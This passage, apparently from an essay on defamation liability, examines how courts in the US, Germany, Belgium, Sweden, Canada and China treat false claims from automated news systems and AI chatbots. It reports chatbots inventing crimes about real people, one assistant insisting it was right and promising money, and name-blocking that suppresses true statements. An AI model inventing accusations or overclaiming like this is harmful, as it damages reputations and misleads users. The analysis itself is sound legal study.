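There is no such rule with a language model, so the court would have to examine who chose the model for court reporting, what tests they ran, and who decided to publish without checking the text.

Sanders also compares these cases with product liability. Many people help design a can opener, and someone injured by a faulty one doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake. By analogy, Vale would only have to show that the system was defective, perhaps because a safer design would have stopped when the court's numbers changed.

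American courts have been reluctant to apply this reasoning to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's information as a product, partly because it feared that the threat of such lawsuits would discourage authors and publishers. A newspaper would make the same argument about its court reports.

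A simpler rule would make publishers pay for any defamatory falsehood, however careful they had been. English law long took roughly this approach. In 1908 the Sunday Chronicle published a humorous article about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones misbehaving in France. The writer said he had made the character up, but a real barrister of that name sued and won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 1910. A language model does something very similar when it attaches an invented crime to a real person's name.

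Liability without fault would remove the advantage of leaving stories unread and place the cost on the company that profits from them. But it would also punish a publisher that had checked everything it reasonably could, and might lead small newspapers to stop reporting court cases. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled out such liability for defamation suits by private people against news media in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), at least on matters of public concern. The most practical approach there is therefore to examine how the newspaper designed, tested and supervised its system, which also rewards the precautions that would have protected Vale.

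### Why a newsroom can't defend itself like a search engine

Search companies have long faced defamation claims over automated text. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2018) noted that plaintiffs outside the United States have had some success against Google over the phrases it suggests as people type. In 2012 an Australian court held Google liable as a publisher because the company knew of a complaint and did not remove the material within a reasonable time.

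Lewis, Sanders and Carmody argue in *Libel by Algorithm?* that news organizations cannot adopt defences like those of Google and other providers of algorithmic content. A search engine can say that it automatically arranges what other people have written in response to a user's query. The newspaper in Vale's case decided more than that. It chose the court's table, approved the sentence and published it under its own name, although no one had asked for it. Because the sentence existed nowhere else, it would be odd for the newspaper to call itself a neutral channel.

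In the United States, the strongest defence for online services is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996, after a court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a message on its bulletin board. Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", which means anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

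The newspaper's website is an online service too, so Section 230 protects the newspaper when a reader falsely calls Vale a thief in a comment. Section 230 doesn't cover the automated story, because the newspaper created that itself. It also doesn't apply if the newspaper prints the reader's comment in its paper edition.

A newspaper that published a language model's draft might argue that the model's developer was the other provider, and a 1998 case offers some support. AOL, an internet company, paid the gossip writer Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his column and had the right to demand changes. When Drudge published a false accusation against a White House aide, a federal court held that Section 230 protected AOL, though the judge openly disliked the result. But Drudge wrote the column independently, whereas a newspaper that gives a model notes and a prompt, then edits the draft, has almost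 certainly helped to develop the text.

The argument is also weak if Section 230 doesn't cover text composed by AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* argues that it likely doesn't protect AI companies. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* argues that it does protect Google's automated summaries, which the article describes as attempts to summarize what others have written. It says Section 230 would let Google get a defamation case over the summaries dismissed quickly, and that without it Google would need the more expensive argument that an algorithm can't have the knowledge defamation requires.

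Techdirt has a point when a summary accurately repeats an accusation from someone else's website, because another provider supplied the accusation. That reasoning doesn't cover a summary that adds a conviction no other provider supplied. The argument about knowledge is also too weak, because a court can still consider what the people who run the algorithm knew, even though the algorithm itself has no state of mind.

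### Deciding in advance who answers

Some countries avoid part of this inquiry by settling beforehand who is liable for a published text. Under the Belgian constitution, liability falls first on the author, then on the publisher, the printer and finally the distributor. If the author is known and lives in Belgium, nobody further down the list is liable. The rule is meant to protect authors from private censorship, because a printer who can't be sued over an article has less reason to demand changes to it.

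This order of liability assumes that the article has an author. In *Supervising Automated Journalists in the Newsroom*, Ombelet, Kuczerawy and Valcke (2016) used copyright law to look for the author of an automated story, since no court had decided the question. Under Belgian law, an author is a person who has made creative choices. An editor who selects the data and decides what the story should cover might qualify. So might a journalist who also writes the program, as Ken Schwencke did with the Los Angeles Times's Quakebot. If nobody's contribution is creative enough, the story has no author and liability moves to the publisher.

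A Belgian publisher that replaces a reporter with software may therefore lose its protection and become the first party liable, as the reporter would have been. Putting an employee's name on the story, as Cleveland.com did by mistake with Kaitlin Durbin, should not restore that protection. The test that Ombelet and colleagues use depends on who made the creative choices.

However, the test is awkward because an editor who carefully shapes an automated story is more likely to count as its author, and so to be personally liable, than one who publishes it without changing it. Copyright law is meant to decide who owns a text, and creativity is a poor guide to who could have prevented an error in it.

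The Belgian publisher is first in line for liability, but Vale would still have to show that it was at fault, for instance because it had assigned nobody to check the facts. Ombelet, Kuczerawy and Valcke write in *Employing Robot Journalists* that the data supplier, the editor and the publisher could all be accused of negligence if the data were false and nobody had checked them sufficiently. A criminal case is much less likely to succeed, because criminal defamation in Belgium requires malicious intent.

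In Sweden, each newspaper must appoint a responsible editor, who must be a human being with the authority to decide everything it prints. That editor alone is criminally liable for defamation in the newspaper, even in articles the editor never read. The reporter isn't liable. Someone seeking damages can also claim them from the newspaper's owner.

The lack of a human author therefore makes no difference in Sweden, because the author of a newspaper article was never legally responsible for it. Vale would not have to find out who wrote the rule or who ignored the court's notice. The responsible editor could still defend the story by showing that publication was justified and that the statement had reasonable grounds. A court would then have to consider whether an official table provided reasonable grounds when the newspaper's own software had misread it.

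The Swedish editor has the power to stop automated stories, unlike a junior editor who must approve 500 texts a week to keep the job. This helps justify holding one person responsible for thousands of stories that no one could read, though it may seem harsh. An editor who personally faces prosecution also has a strong reason not to let an automated system write about criminal cases until it has proved reliable.

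| | Who answers if a reporter wrote the story | Who answers if software wrote it | What still has to be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The reporter and the publisher | The publisher | Whether people at the publisher were negligent or, for public figures, showed actual malice |
| Belgium | The reporter, if known and living in Belgium | The publisher, unless an editor or programmer counts as the author | Whether that person or company was at fault |
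| Sweden | The responsible editor, with the owner also liable for damages | The same | Whether publication was justified and had reasonable grounds |

### The Kiel ruling

A German court has ruled on an automated false statement like one a template system might publish. The defendant ran a business information website whose software extracted information from notices that companies are legally required to publish, and used it to answer searches. The site falsely reported that a company had no assets, which could easily frighten off customers and lenders.

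On February 29, 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel held the website's operator directly liable, according to *Legal Monitor Q4/2024* (Künstner, Walter and Suhr, 2024). The operator could not excuse itself by saying it had taken no part in an automatic process, because it had deliberately used the software, which was wrongly programmed. The court also noted that the operator claimed the data as its own and had expressly accepted responsibility for the content.

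Künstner and colleagues call the software AI, but it did a similar task to Bloomberg's and Reuters's headline systems. The reasoning would apply easily to a newspaper, which also chooses its software deliberately and presents the stories as its own. The law firm SKW Schwarz describes a general principle in German law that treats a platform as the publisher of other people's content if the platform adopts it as its own.

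The court's reference to wrongly programmed software leaves some doubt about whether its reasoning covers language models, which can invent a statement without any faulty rule. A German ruling of May 2026 went further under a different law, on unfair competition. A business's chatbot had credited its managing directors with specialist titles that did not exist. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that the business would have been responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. The same month, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), treated Google's AI overviews as Google's own statements. None of the three defendants was a news publisher, but a newspaper would find it even harder to argue that the text on its website belongs to someone else.

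The Kiel court could avoid the problem of the software's state of mind because German law lets a person or company demand that someone stop making a false and damaging statement without proving fault. But damages usually require intent or negligence. In Germany, Vale could therefore have the false report of a conviction removed however careful the newspaper had been. To be compensated for a lost job, he would have to show that the people running the system should have noticed the court's new numbers.

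## When AI companies and their customers are liable for generated statements

Suppose four different systems tell people that a court convicted Martin Vale of theft, when in fact the judge cleared him:

- The newspaper's template system publishes the sentence as a court report.
- A reporter has a language model turn notes into a story. The model writes "convicted" where the notes have "cleared", and an editor approves the draft.
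- Vale is a plumber, and a website that lists local tradespeople has a customer chatbot, which runs on another company's model. A customer asks the chatbot about Vale and gets the sentence in reply.
- A neighbor asks a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, who Martin Vale is, and gets the same answer.

| Setting | Who chose the task | Who could check the sentence | Who can correct it | Who profits |
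|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template story | The newspaper | The newspaper | The newspaper | The newspaper |
| Edited draft | The reporter and editor | Both of them, against the notes | The newspaper | The newspaper, and the developer through its fee |
| Customer chatbot | The website, within which the customer picks the question | The website, but only with software; the customer, by looking it up | The website, or the developer if the fault is in the model | The website and the developer |
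| General assistant | The neighbor, from the almost unlimited tasks the developer allows | The developer, but only with software; the neighbor, by looking it up | The developer | The developer |

In the first two settings Vale can find the sentence, and the newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it. In the other two, one person reads the sentence in a private conversation, and Vale will hear of it only if that person tells him. If he asks the same question himself, he may get a different answer. A single reader can still do him a lot of harm, for instance a customer who was about to hire him to put in a bathroom and decides not to.

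The developer's role also grows from one setting to the next. The developer has no part in the template story if the newspaper wrote its own software, and it only supplied a tool for the edited draft. With the general assistant, the developer is the only company involved, and nobody reads the sentence before the neighbor does.

### Businesses that answer for their chatbots

The best-known ruling on a customer chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

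British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one page of the site was more reliable than another.

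The exchange took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older type, but the ruling didn't depend on how it worked. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was easy because the airline had misinformed its own customer about its own fares. Vale isn't the website's customer, so it owes him no such duty. He would have to sue it for defamation, and it would probably reply that the developer's model had made up the conviction. Rivers's reasoning suggests that this reply should fail, as a similar one did in the Kiel case, though the website might recover some of the money from the developer under their contract.

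A Chinese case had the opposite result. A general assistant gave a user wrong information about a university's campus. When the user objected, the assistant insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in a ruling reported in January 2026. It held that the assistant could not make promises on the company's behalf, that the user had to prove fault, and that the company had taken reasonable care, partly by displaying warnings. The user had also shown no real loss. Air Canada could have tested its chatbot on its own refund rules, but no developer can test an assistant on every fact about every university.

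### American lawsuits against developers

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that a gun rights group had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarized passages that Riehl pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the document instead, it replied that it had no internet access. Riehl kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl realized this within an hour and a half and never published the claim.

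Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had said that it couldn't open the document and OpenAI warned users about errors. It found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it had acted with the actual malice that Walters, as a public figure, had to prove. The court also relied on Walters's admission that the answer did him no harm.

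Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk". An expert for OpenAI had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, pointed out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. A smaller developer might fail the same test.

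Goldman thought the lawsuit so weak that it offers only limited lessons, which seems right, because the only reader disbelieved the statement and the plaintiff conceded that he had lost nothing. An article for AEI, an American think tank, argued more broadly that someone whom a chatbot defames should be unlikely to win against the developer and more likely to win against a newspaper that reprints the falsehood, since this encourages developers to reduce errors and journalists to check for them. That works when a journalist stands between the model and the public. The neighbor who asked about Vale is not a journalist, so Vale would probably have nobody to sue under this rule.

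Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported, but the ruling did not address the merits. On those, the case differs sharply from Walters's because readers believed the statement and say they acted on it.

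The activist Robby Starbuck has sued two developers. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement produced no ruling on the law.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million over 22 answers, which included invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. He had first complained publicly in December 2023, about an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee then corresponded with him, and two months later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. All 22 answers came after he sent two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative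 influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google told the court he had deliberately misused its tools to get the statements and had not named anyone who believed them.

On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge's opinion, holds that the letters might help prove actual malice. Google knew about the false statements if the letters listed them and reached people in charge of the system who could have acted but did nothing. Walters, by contrast, had never asked OpenAI to correct anything.

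Starbuck's other evidence came from the chatbot. He alleges that it generated text saying it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe a system he accused of constantly lying. Adams called the theory of bias "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides exchanged evidence, because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff has to show only that the claim is possible.

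The confession is very weak evidence, because a language model asked how many people it has misled can give an exact answer without consulting any record, as DeepSeek's model did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Google's logs could show who received which answer, and Starbuck can now ask for them. The ruling is less of a victory than it may look, because Adams did not decide that Google had defamed anyone. Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments for dismissal relied on Section 230.

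The most recent of these cases also depends on what the company did after a complaint. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inside a prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that they described him as serving a life sentence for the murder of three women and cited Wikipedia, which did not say this. The software may have confused Keene with the prisoner he had befriended for the FBI. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false statements had continued until late September, long after he told Google about them. Google had not yet responded.

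### Google's AI overviews in German courts

German courts have gone further against a developer, partly because they can order a company to stop without finding it at fault. In January 2026 someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, which suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche", meaning scam. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first article the overview cited did not mention the publisher.

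The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first letter, a search still produced much the same text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with one of the dubious companies.

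In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ordered Google to stop showing false claims about a publisher in an AI overview, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it used its own words and structure, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and came from algorithms that only Google could influence. German law excuses search engines from checking the pages they list because they have no contact with the people who write them and the internet would be unusable without search engines. But the court reasoned that Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it, and that people could still search without AI overviews. It also noted that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had made the false claims.

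In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considered the theory of liability unusual, although the falsehood itself was ordinary. Other courts may not adopt the theory. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges saw Google as supplying only the technical framework and thought users understood the text as a summary of other people's websites. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach because it keeps the traditional line between those who create content and those who pass it on.

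The two rulings applied different laws, and both may be right about the kind of text they describe. If an overview accurately repeats what a website says, the website is the source of the claim and the injured person can sue its owner. When the software connects two companies that no website had connected, it is not repeating a website's claim.

### Whether a warning is enough

Developers warn users that answers may contain errors. The Georgia court found that OpenAI's warnings helped show both that a reasonable reader would not have believed the answer and that OpenAI had taken care. Goldman noted that if such warnings are always enough, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

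Adams refused to consider Google's warnings until she knew what they said, how prominent they were and which users had seen them. She also noted that in Delaware a plaintiff need not prove that the reader believed the statement. She added that Google had cited no case on how a warning about accidental errors affects a claim that the company made false statements on purpose, a point that could matter more at trial.

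In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The court responded by applying a rule from newspaper law. German courts hold a newspaper responsible for a front-page headline that is false on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI overview is also complete in itself, and this one gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overviews would lose much of their value if everybody had to check every link. Air Canada was also held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

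The Munich reasoning is more convincing than Georgia's as a general rule. A notice that any answer may be wrong doesn't help the neighbor decide whether this one is, and a newspaper could not escape liability for its report on Vale by printing the same notice on page one. But the Georgia court also had a more specific warning to consider, because ChatGPT had responded to Riehl that it could not read the document he wanted summarized. That gave him a good reason to distrust the summary that followed. Such a warning deserves weight, though it would deserve more if the system had not then produced the summary.

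### What EU product liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took all reasonable care. The new version expressly counts software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. In some circumstances, a court can presume that a product is defective if the injured person faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

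This might seem to give Vale an easy claim against the developer of the general assistant, but he would face two obstacles. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The directive also lists the kinds of harm that count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
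- damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The directive does not list harm to reputation among the types of damage it covers, and its preamble excludes purely financial loss, so Vale could not recover the price of the bathroom job. Wolf River could not use the directive at all, because only human beings can claim under it.

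A false sentence might still fall under the directive if it causes physical injury. In the nearest precedent, an Austrian newspaper, the Kronen Zeitung, advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that wrong advice in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product.

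If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would presumably cite that ruling and the preamble. The injured user would answer that the software produced the mistake, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink had nothing to do with it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Court of Justice has not yet had to choose between them. Vale could try the user's argument if the accusation caused him diagnosed depression, but he would have to show that the software was defective, not just that one answer was false.

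A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have been more relevant to him. It was meant to help people who sue under national laws that require fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. National law would still have decided which harms count, and these could have included damage to reputation. The help would have been modest, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems under EU law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs defamation by AI, as the German cases illustrate.

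### The argument for treating a developer as a publisher

Several of these disputes come down to whether a developer should answer for its system's statements as a newspaper answers for its articles. The argument that it should has four premises about the developer and one about responsibility:

1. The developer shapes the output, by choosing the training text, the methods and the standing instructions.
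2. It profits from the output.
3. It can reduce the number of false statements.
4. It can correct a false statement once somebody reports it.
5. A company that shapes a text, profits from it, and can prevent and correct its errors should answer for it as a publisher does.

The second premise is true but does little to support the conclusion. A telephone company also profits from calls in which people slander each other, and nobody holds it responsible for the slander.

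The first is true only in a general sense. OpenAI's choices make ChatGPT more or less likely to invent a crime, but nobody there chose the sentence about Walters. The newspaper in Vale's case, by contrast, had approved the words "was convicted of". A developer that adds a search engine has more influence over each answer, because it also determines which pages the model reads. This is one reason the argument is stronger for Google's overviews than for an assistant that answers from its training alone.

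The third premise has good support, since models differ widely in how often they invent things and newer ones do it less. Critics of publisher liability correctly point out that a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't read each answer before it goes out, but AP didn't read each earnings story either, and it was still responsible for them. AP made up for the lack of review by limiting the system and testing its sentences. A developer that offers to answer any question about any person has chosen to do without those limits. It can still have software compare an answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, and that check would probably have caught the confusion between the publisher and the other companies.

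An editor can correct an article by changing one text, but a developer has to stop a model from repeating a false claim in any wording. The simplest way is to block the name of the person the claim is about. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block prevented further libels of Hood, but it also prevented true statements about him and about anyone else with his name.

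The main danger to lawful speech is that liability will make AI developers too cautious. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. A developer loses little by leaving out a plumber called Martin Vale, but Vale might lose customers. The developer may also decline to repeat well-founded accusations against powerful people, who are the most likely to sue. Too much caution is a more realistic risk than a shutdown. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that it had offered no evidence.

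Responsibility also depends on what the user does. Someone who asks for a short story in which Martin Vale steals a car, and then posts it as news, has created the libel, and the developer should not be liable for it. The neighbor who asked an open question did nothing wrong. Leading questions fall between these cases. The search that harmed the Munich publisher contained the word "scam", but Google had suggested the word. Starbuck's prompts will be an issue in his case, because an answer that took unusual effort to get is less likely to have reached anyone else. A user who republishes an answer becomes responsible for checking it, as a newspaper does when it publishes an edited draft, but this doesn't necessarily release the developer from responsibility.

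The argument for treating a developer as a publisher is strongest for factual answers about real people that the developer presents as reliable and that the user did not steer. It is weak for text that a user commissions, edits and publishes. Accepting the argument would not make developers liable for every false statement, because American newspapers are liable only if they were at fault, and developers treated as publishers would have the same protection. Walters lost even though the court applied the ordinary standard of a reasonable publisher.

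### Negligence, strict liability and a duty after notice

If courts decide that a developer can be liable for a false statement, they could require negligence, apply strict liability (liability without fault), or hold the developer liable only if it failed to act after someone reported the falsehood.

| Rule | What Vale must prove, besides falsehood and harm | What it rewards | Who bears the loss from an error that care could not prevent |
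|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer's care fell short | Precautions that courts or experts recognize as standard | Vale |
| Strict liability | Nothing more | Any precaution cheaper than the harm it prevents, including silence | The developer |
| Duty after notice | The developer knew and did not act | Quick, competent handling of complaints | Vale, until he complains |

Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million questions a day about named people, and 1 answer in 100,000 contains a serious false accusation that does $2,000 of harm on average. The assistant would make 100 such accusations a day, causing $200,000 of harm. A new checking system would cost $60,000 a day and prevent half of the accusations.

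The system is worth installing because it costs $60,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would install it to save money, assuming the victims claim compensation. Under negligence, the developer ought to install it, but an injured person has to show that a careful company would have done so, which requires an expert who understands the developer's engineering. Walters presented no such evidence and lost on that ground, among others.

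If a developer is liable only when it repeats an error after the victim complains, it loses nearly all of its incentive to reduce errors. If only 1 victim in 20 finds out, complains and then suffers a repetition, the developer's daily liability is about $10,000. Halving the errors would save it $5,000, so it would not spend $60,000 to do so. It would do better to hire people to answer complaints.

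Strict liability looks best on these figures, but the figures leave out the value of true answers. The developer earns only a small part of what a useful answer about a plumber is worth to the customer and the plumber. If it had to pay for every error, it might refuse such questions even where the answers did more good than harm. The Georgia court rightly saw this problem. In the United States, the *Gertz* ruling might also bar strict liability.

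A duty after notice does least to prevent the first error, but it is the easiest to justify once somebody has complained, because the developer can no longer say it had no way of knowing which of its billions of sentences was false. Starbuck and Keene both rely on this. The Munich judges thought a duty to check might begin with notice, but they didn't have to decide because the publisher had complained twice. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. A company that can compare its summary with the sources has no reason to ignore a complaint just because the error takes some work to confirm.

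Relying on complaints is weak because chatbot answers are private. Vale and his friends can read a newspaper's false report about him, but he may never learn what an assistant told a customer. Wolf River found out only because former customers explained why they had canceled. A duty after notice therefore works better alongside negligence than in place of it. Negligence would cover the developer's testing and design before anyone complains, and a complaint would then require the developer to check the particular statement and stop repeating it.

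The developer often has accounts and logs, so it could also send the correction to each user who received the false answer, which a newspaper usually can't do for its readers. Courts could consider this when judging whether a developer responded reasonably to a complaint, although searching private conversations for Vale's name would raise privacy problems.

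## Applying newsroom limits to general-purpose AI

Liability mostly takes effect after a false statement has harmed someone. News organizations also limited their automated writing systems beforehand, and AI companies could do the same with general-purpose AI. A rule modeled on newsroom practice would let a company release such a system only for tasks on a published list. For each task, the company would have to:

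- test the system on the kind of input it will receive
- require a stated check before anyone relies on the output
- have a procedure for correcting errors
- name the person or company that answers for the output.

AP came close to this with its earnings stories, which it tested for months before it stopped checking each one. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a long way off, because it accepts almost any request and nobody reads the answer before the user does. But a company could adopt parts of the rule separately, and some suit general-purpose AI much better than others.

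### Listing the permitted tasks

OpenAI used to release its models in roughly this way. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in early 2021 OpenAI set detailed requirements case by case and did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts. It also had guidelines for writing and editing articles. Customers had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI let them go ahead without waiting. On November 9, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations instead.

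A list of approved applications would hardly have worked for ChatGPT, because users decide what to do with it after its release. OpenAI and Anthropic now mainly list what users may not do and allow nearly everything else. This matters most for uses that nobody foresaw, such as turning court records into news. Users don't have to wait for the developer to consider such a use, as they would with an approval list, and can continue until the developer objects.

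Both companies still require approval for a few sensitive uses. OpenAI has to review any use for national security or law enforcement, and the exceptions it grants apply "only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites people who do legitimate security work to apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Approval is practical here because few people apply and the possible harm is large enough to justify the paperwork.

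The EU's AI Act has a concept close to task scope, called intended purpose. It means "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions described in the developer's instructions and sales material. The Act's strictest rules depend largely on this purpose. Software meant for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk, so its developer must test it for that purpose, and an employer that uses it must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

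A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. The Act defines it by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many distinct tasks. The developer must document the model's intended tasks and usage policy, but the Act doesn't confine the model to those tasks. If another company adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, that company takes on the developer's duties for the adapted system. This sensibly places the limit on the company that chooses the task, since only that company knows what the system will do. Writing news is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a newspaper that has a chatbot write court reports must consider the labelling rule but doesn't have to test the chatbot first.

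### Testing a system that will answer anything

Nobody knows in advance what people will ask a general assistant, but testers can try a sample of likely questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest such tests on news, which the European Broadcasting Union carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In June and July 2025, they evaluated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context.

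They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in an average of about 35 percent of theirs ((4 × 45 − 76) ÷ 3).

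An answer could be true and still count toward the headline figure of almost half if it cited the wrong source. The judges also worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which may have made them strict. Even so, they found major inaccuracies in a fifth of the answers, and a newspaper with that error rate in its articles would soon lose its readers.

The assistants were already improving. Connor reported that the BBC had used the same method in February 2025 and found significant problems in more than half of the answers. EBU members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models in the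 study with ones that produce far fewer fabrications, so its figures are a poor guide to how assistants perform now.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a smaller test in 2026, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. The most common weaknesses were presenting outdated figures as current and describing rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which chatbots get the facts right but fail on context and judgment.

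Results like these can help a company set limits. After reading Full Fact's report, a company could have its assistant ask users where in the United Kingdom they live before explaining which benefits they can claim.

A test of this size can't show how often an assistant falsely accuses private people such as Martin Vale, the plumber from Eastbrook. Suppose, as before, that 1 answer in 100,000 about a named person contains a serious false accusation. The chance that 3,000 such answers would contain none is

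(1 − 1/100,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.97

so even a test as large as the EBU's would almost certainly miss the problem. A developer could have the assistant answer questions about a million people, use software to pick out the answers that mention crimes, and have staff check only those. That is expensive but feasible, and the developer is the only party likely to have the means to do it.

### Requiring a check before anyone relies on the text

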